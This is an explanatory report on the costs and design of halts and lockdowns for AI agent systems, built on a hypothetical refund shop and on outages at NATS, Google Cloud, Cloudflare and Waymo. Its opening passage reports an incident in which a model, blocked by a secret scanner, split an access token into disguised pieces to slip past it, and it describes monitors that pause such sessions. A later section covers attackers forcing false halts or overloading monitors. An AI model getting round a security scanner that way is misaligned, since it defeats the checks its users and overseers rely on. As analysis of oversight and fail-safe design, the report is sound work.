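Some halts can be lifted by the user, without a supervisor. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a monitor for a model that can work on a task for very long periods. The monitor examines the whole course of the work for signs that the model is getting around a restriction. If it finds any, it can pause the session and alert the user, who examines the session and may let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI also made it easier for users to inspect the model's actions. The first safeguards were deliberately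 conservative, and the company has since tuned them to reduce unnecessary interruptions.

This arrangement is quick because the user already knows the task, but the user also wants it finished, which can affect the decision. In one incident before the monitor existed, a scanner blocked the model after detecting an access token. The model split the token into two disguised pieces and later rejoined them. It told the user this was to get around the scanner, so an attentive user could have recognised the problem, but one who cared only about the result might have let it continue. OpenAI reports no serious circumvention in the weeks after it restored access, but gives no figures on how often users wrongly continue a paused session. It also doesn't mention requiring a written reason or involving a second person. For its much wider pause in September, the company required a confirmed fix and further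 testing before it resumed.

The refund shop could divide the authority in a similar way:

| What has stopped | Who may unlock it | What they record |
|---|---|---|
| One customer's session | The clerk responsible for that customer | A cause from the list |
| All agents, with a known cause | A supervisor | The full record |
| All agents, after an integrity failure, an unknown cause or a third lockdown in a week | A supervisor and a second person who had no part in the change | The full record, with two separate explanations |

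## What lockdown costs in lost availability

Until someone unlocks the refund shop's agents, its customers wait. Availability expresses this loss as a share of time:

availability = running time / (running time + time locked).

With fixed windows, chance alone locks the shop about once in 35 days, or 840 hours. If each unlock takes 4 hours, availability is 840 / 844 = 99.5%, so the shop loses about 0.5% of its time. If nobody is on call overnight and the unlock takes 16 hours, it loses 1.9%. The sliding window that the shop actually uses causes a false halt about every 226 hours, which makes the loss more than three times as large:

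| Time to unlock | Time lost with a false halt every 35 days | Time lost with a false halt every 226 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 85 minutes | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| 4 hours | 0.5% | 1.7% |
| 16 hours | 1.9% | 6.6% |

Sixteen hours is close to the worst case for a supervisor who works from 9:00 to 17:00, because the system would have to halt just after she leaves. If it halts at a random time overnight, she returns about eight hours later on average.

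Even the smaller losses are large by the standards of payment systems. PayPal's gateway has 99.999% availability, which allows about five minutes of downtime a year. A four-hour halt would use up 45 years of that downtime.

### When a halt pays for itself

A halt is worth its cost on average if

q × H > C,

where q is the chance that the halt is real, H is the harm that a real halt averts, and C is the cost of any halt, real or false. If 1 halt in 6 is real, H must exceed 6 × C. At $2,000 a halt, the shop pays $12,000 for six halts, and the one real halt among them has to avert more than that. With the sliding window, closer to 1 halt in 20 is real, and the required harm rises to $40,000. The price fault passes both tests, since it would have cost the shop nearly $90,000 in the 85 minutes before the unlock.

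A slower unlock raises C, but it doesn't always change the answer. The halt costs the shop about $1,400 an hour, and the price fault would have cost about $62,000 an hour. If the fault would have continued until a person looked at it, the harm avoided is about 44 times the cost of the halt, whether the person arrives after one hour or sixteen.

Unlocking quickly matters more when something else limits the harm. If the shop adds the $15,000 daily limit on refunds, a fault can do at most $15,000 of damage in a day. If 1 halt in 6 responds to a real fault, the lockdown pays only if each halt costs less than $2,500. At $1,400 an hour, the supervisor has about 107 minutes to unlock. Every other safeguard the shop adds reduces the value of the lockdown, so an operator with good spending limits should be less willing to accept long halts.

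This rule leaves out some of the harm a halt can do, including half-finished work. ETN reports that Check Point's examples are a software migration, a customer's request and a report. An unfinished report can usually wait, but a migration that stops halfway may leave neither the old system nor the new one usable. In the refund shop, an agent may have promised a customer money but not sent it. If all 20 agents stop mid-conversation and a clerk needs ten minutes to sort out each conversation, the halt creates more than three hours of extra work.

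The rule also leaves out services that depend on the locked system. If a business process needs three services, each available 99.5% of the time, and they fail at different times, the process is available 0.995³ = 98.5% of the time. The operator who sets the lockdown's limits may never see these losses, because other companies or departments bear them.

False halts may also lead people to switch the lockdown off. On the earlier assumptions, the lockdown responds to real trouble about twice a year and averts nearly $90,000 of harm each time. A manager who tires of false halts and disables it for a month therefore gives up about $15,000 of expected protection, which is more than seven false halts would have cost.

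### A flight plan that stopped UK air traffic software

On 28 August 2023, the software that processes flight plans at NATS, the UK's main air traffic control company, stopped itself. The Civil Aviation Authority's *Independent Review of NATS (En Route) Plc’s Flight Planning System Failure* (2024) traces this to the plan for one flight from Los Angeles to Paris.

The software had to find the points where the flight would enter and leave UK airspace. For the exit, it chose a point with the code DVL, which can mean Deauville in France or Devil's Lake in North Dakota. In the airline's plan, it stood for Devil's Lake, so the aircraft appeared to leave the UK long before it arrived. The software treated this as corrupt data and disconnected itself to keep the data away from controllers. Its backup took over, received the same plan, ran the same code and disconnected too, so both had stopped within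 about 20 seconds.

Controllers still had stored data for the next four hours, but it was going out of date. Staff could enter about 60 plans an hour by hand, while the software handled about 800 in a busy hour. They used most of this capacity to update flights already in the air, and NATS had to restrict departures. The limit was 360 flights an hour at 11:00 and 30 by 13:00. NATS lifted the last restrictions at 18:03.

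Nobody reported a safety incident as a direct result, so in that sense the halt was fail-safe. But it affected more than 700,000 passengers, about 300,000 of whom had their flights cancelled, and some didn't get home until the following weekend. The review puts the total cost at roughly £75 million to £100 million. The restrictions lasted seven hours, or 0.08% of a year, so yearly availability would still have looked respectable at 99.92%. The failure was so expensive because it fell on a public holiday, one of the busiest days of the year for passengers.

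Recovery took hours because the right people got involved late. The faulty plan stayed at the front of a queue, and another program resent it each time engineers reconnected the system, so the system halted again after every restart. The specialist on call was at home, an hour and a half from the site, and couldn't do a full restart remotely. The team didn't ask the manufacturer for help until more than four hours after the failure. The manufacturer estimates that it then found the solution within 30 minutes.

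NATS has since added filters that catch such a plan before it reaches the software. The review also recommended matching the number of engineers on site to the amount of air traffic, and favoured extra cover only for summer and other busy periods. NATS calculated that having specialists on site at all times would take 102 more staff and cost between £11.5 million and £16.9 million a year. A specialist on site would have shortened this failure but not prevented it. Even if constant cover did prevent such failures, it would have to prevent one every four to nine years to pay for itself.

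NATS and the review panel also disagreed about the halt itself, along much the same lines as the two views of lockdown. NATS argued that stopping everything and alerting an engineer was safest, because the software couldn't determine whether one plan or many were faulty. The panel thought the software should have been designed to set the bad plan aside and carry on. The manufacturer objected that later messages amend earlier ones, so a missing plan could corrupt the updates that follow it. A compromise would be to set aside the first bad plan, have a person enter that flight by hand, and stop the software only if more bad plans followed. The software had processed over 15 million plans without this problem, so a single odd plan was a more likely explanation than a general fault.

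### When Google's own checker failed

The NATS software stopped deliberately, but Google Cloud, which rents computing services to other companies, stopped serving many requests on 12 June 2025 because the program that checks them had crashed. Ventrata, one of the companies affected, reproduced Google's incident report for its own customers in *Google Cloud APIs Degradation* (2025).

The program, Service Control, checks whether each request has permission and is within its quota. In May, Google added a quota check that couldn't handle blank fields. The faulty code never ran during the gradual release because only a certain kind of policy change triggered it. When someone made such a change with blank fields on 12 June, Google's systems copied it around the world within seconds, and Service Control crashed repeatedly in every region.

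Engineers identified the cause within 10 minutes and had disabled the faulty check everywhere within 40. But in the largest regions, so many copies of Service Control restarted together that they overloaded the database they all needed, much like the surge after OpenAI's circuit breaker released. Full recovery took up to 2 hours and 40 minutes. Google doesn't say how many people were affected, but ITPro's *Google pins weekend outage on "unexercised" feature* mentions tens of thousands of user reports about Google Cloud, Spotify, Discord and other services.

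The outage also disabled tools needed for the recovery. Google's status page was down, so its first public report came about an hour after the crashes began. Staff at the software company GitLab had trouble opening Google's control panel and couldn't load its support page, according to GitLab's *Incident Review*. A lockdown can cause the same problem if the unlock screen or the supervisor's login relies on the system that has stopped.

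*Cloudflare service outage June 12, 2025* (Hartman and Desai, 2025) describes an outage of 2 hours and 28 minutes at Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites. Many of its products use a storage service that ran partly on an outside cloud provider, which failed that day. Cloudflare's access product fails closed when it can't confirm who a user is, so every login that depended on identity failed. The emergency override for another product used the same storage, so it was unavailable too.

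Cloudflare chose to give up some protection in its test that separates people from bots. It activated switches that bypassed failing checks so that visitors could continue. While the switches were on, someone could use a valid pass more than once, which gave attackers a possible way around the test. Hartman and Desai say the test could still detect bots.

Google plans to divide Service Control into separate parts that fail open, so requests still go through if one check fails. It is also introducing new features and data changes more gradually and adding random delays to restarts.

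Failing open makes sense for a quota check, because the likely result is some excess use for a few hours. The refund shop could treat its budget trigger the same way, since a runaway agent costs $100 an hour and a halt costs $1,400 an hour. If the budget counter crashes, the shop could let the agents work for another hour while someone repairs the counter. It shouldn't let them keep working if the monitor crashes, because running without the monitor could cost $62,000 an hour. The budget exception needs a time limit, or an attacker who can crash the counter gets unlimited spending.

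Failing open can also postpone damage rather than prevent it. During a network fault in July 2025, Google's equipment failed open as designed and customers noticed nothing at first, according to Pingoru's *Google Cloud incident* (2025). Eleven minutes after engineers found the cause, the network's layout changed. The equipment, still in a fail-open state, sent traffic along poor routes, and the congestion caused delays and lost data.

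A safety check for AI models has also caused an outage. On 27 February 2026, a faulty configuration change reduced the capacity of the filtering service that all of Google's Gemini models use. Google Cloud (2026) reports that customers received more errors for 1 hour and 58 minutes. Google listed stricter validation of changes and better alerts as remedies, and did not announce that the filter would fail open.

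### Waymo's cars and the queue for a human answer

Waymo runs driverless taxis in San Francisco. On 20 December 2025, a power cut darkened traffic lights across nearly a third of the city. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes first ask company staff to confirm that they may go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) explains that the company introduced these confirmations out of caution when its service was new. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the requests came faster than staff could answer them.

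Waymo (2026) told the California regulator that the first lights failed around noon and that its cars coped well for several hours. At about 17:00, requests rose far above the usual number, and some cars stood at intersections waiting for an answer. Waymo suspended the service at about 17:55 and resumed it in most areas the next day.

Between noon and 23:00, 829 of its cars drove in the affected area and made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes. Some of these stops came from ordinary congestion rather than a dark traffic light. In more than 96% of cases, the car eventually drove on by itself, and in the rest, people had to retrieve it.

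Standing still isn't the least harmful state for a car in the middle of an intersection, because it can block other people. At least three Waymo cars obstructed emergency services, according to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority's *Autonomous vehicle driving in South of Market* (2026). They delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and blocked firefighters on their way to two fires, including the one that had caused the power cut. The authority also reports more than 1,500 stalled cars, but that figure seems to be the number of stops, not cars.

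Philip Koopman, an expert on the safety of self-driving vehicles, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software didn't appear to have failed and called the event an "operational management failure". The cars behaved as designed, but each request needed a person to handle it, and one power cut caused a great many requests at once.

Waymo now gets an alert when requests about dark signals spike, so it can respond sooner. It can also mark a region as blacked out, which gives the cars more context and reduces the number of requests. The cars then make more of these decisions without a human check. Waymo does not report in either of its accounts how often a person told a waiting car not to go, so it is hard to judge how much the change reduces safety.

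Narrow stops with manual unlocks can cause the same kind of queue. If the shop locks each agent separately and a supervisor needs ten minutes to unlock one, a single faulty agent causes little delay. But if the price fault locks all 20, the last agent waits 3 hours and 20 minutes, longer than the full lockdown took. The shop should therefore let the supervisor lift locks together once she has confirmed that they share a cause.

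### Halting a system on purpose

Anyone who can cause anomalies or spending can stop the refund shop without breaking into anything. Four messages that make agents behave oddly within 20 minutes are enough. If the attacker needs five minutes to trigger each lockdown and the supervisor needs 85 minutes to lift it, the shop runs for 5 minutes in every 90, an availability of about 6%. The cautious restart makes the attack easier, because for a while after unlocking, a single anomaly locks the system again.

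Websites have long had this problem with passwords. To stop people from guessing them, many sites lock an account after, say, five wrong attempts. But anyone who knows a username can then enter five wrong passwords and lock the real user out. In an online auction, a bidder could do this to a rival in the final minutes.

One remedy is a temporary lock. If the account reopens after 15 minutes, an attacker gets at most 480 guesses a day, too few to find a strong password. A temporary lock suits password logins better than refunds, because a wrong password guess does no harm.

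Another option is to count failures by source as well as by account. A website can block the computer that sends the wrong passwords and still admit the user's own computer, which it recognises from earlier logins. The shop could let each customer add only one anomaly to the shared count, and end that customer's session at the second. An attacker would then need four customer accounts to trigger the lockdown, but the price fault would still trigger it because it affects everyone's refunds. A website can also ask for further proof, such as a code sent to the user's phone. The shop could similarly require customers to log in and choose a paid order before an agent reads their message. An attacker would then need to make four real purchases, and the payment details might identify the attacker.

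These remedies reduce the shop's protection against a patient attacker who spreads real fraud over many accounts. The shop still has more reason to adopt them than a website does, because a false lockdown stops refunds for everyone, not just for one user as a false password lock would.

An attacker may also cause false halts to get the anomaly limit raised. If a manager raises it after a week of these halts, the attacker can begin the fraud the next day. The record of each unlock should therefore show which customers caused the anomalies, and the shop should treat repeated halts from related accounts as an attack before it changes any limit.

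Failing open, which means letting the agents continue when the monitor doesn't answer, still leaves the system vulnerable. An attacker can overload the monitor to get bad refunds through, whereas if the agents stopped, the same overload would interrupt the service. For the refund shop, the interruption is usually less harmful.

### Ways to make halts cheaper

An operator can lower C without abandoning the lockdown, but most methods give up some protection:

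| Method | What it saves | What it gives up |
|---|---|---|
| Narrower scope | Healthy agents keep working | Trouble outside the chosen scope continues |
| Read-only mode | Customers still get answers | Agents can still reveal data or mislead customers |
| Manual fallback | Urgent refunds still go out | People make mistakes and may rely on the same bad data |
| Staffed unlock | Halts at night and on holidays are shorter | Remote access gives attackers another way in |
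| Rehearsed recovery | Staff find the cause faster | Routine may hide an unfamiliar fault |

In a read-only mode, the agents can look up orders and draft refunds, but the control layer refuses every action that sends money or changes a record. This mode would have stopped the price fault as completely as a full lockdown. If it prevented a quarter of the $2,000 in complaints and extra work that each halt causes, and 1 halt in 6 were real, the harm a real halt must prevent to justify halting would fall from $12,000 to $9,000. But it is the wrong mode after an integrity failure, because an agent with altered instructions could still read customers' addresses and include them in its replies. The shop could use the read-only mode after anomalies and budget breaches and keep the full halt for integrity failures.

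Whether people can take over the work depends on its volume. The shop receives about 14 refund requests an hour. A clerk who needs five minutes for each could handle 12 of them, and would probably notice a $4,500 refund for a pair of shoes. With 200 agents and ten times the requests, the shop would need 12 clerks on standby. In air traffic control, NATS estimated that about 200 more people could replace 80% of its software's capacity during the seven busiest months, at £10.75 million a year, but with more errors than it considered safe. The Civil Aviation Authority's panel agreed that the extra staff weren't justified. A limited fallback can still help if staff reserve it for the most urgent cases, as NATS did when it exempted some flights from the restrictions.

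If the supplier's model has stopped, a second supplier may be the better fallback. Security executives told ITPro that companies should list the processes that depend on each model and avoid relying on a single provider. They expect small companies to be the most exposed, because they often depend on the same few models. But a refund agent may behave differently on another model, so the shop would have to test the second model on its own refunds beforehand.

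The value of staffing the unlock at night depends on how much an hour of downtime costs then. About seven of the shop's ten yearly false halts under fixed windows would fall outside the supervisor's eight-hour day. Saving eight hours on each, at $1,400 an hour, would be worth almost $80,000 a year, which might pay for someone on call. But most customers are asleep and don't mind if a refund arrives in the morning. If an hour of downtime at night costs only a tenth as much, the saving is less than $8,000. That lower figure doesn't apply to the pumps that cool the vaccine store, because vaccines spoil just as fast at night.

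A one-hour halt every three months, to rehearse finding the cause and unlocking, takes up less than 0.05% of the shop's time. Through rehearsals, NATS might have learned how long the specialist needed to reach the site and that the manufacturer best understood the connection between the two programs. A report on an earlier NATS outage, in December 2014, had criticised the lack of planning for major incidents. The review of the 2023 failure recommended regular rehearsals for the whole industry.

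Telling people early also reduces the disruption a halt causes, without loosening the lockdown. Most of the airlines and airports that spoke to the review panel wanted to hear about a possible problem even if engineers might fix it quickly. NATS held its first conference call with them more than three hours after the failure. It worried that early warnings could cause more disruption than they prevented, a fair concern when airlines might cancel flights too soon. Customers waiting for refunds have less reason to overreact. The shop can send an automatic reply as soon as the lockdown starts, saying that refunds are delayed and that nobody needs to send a second request.
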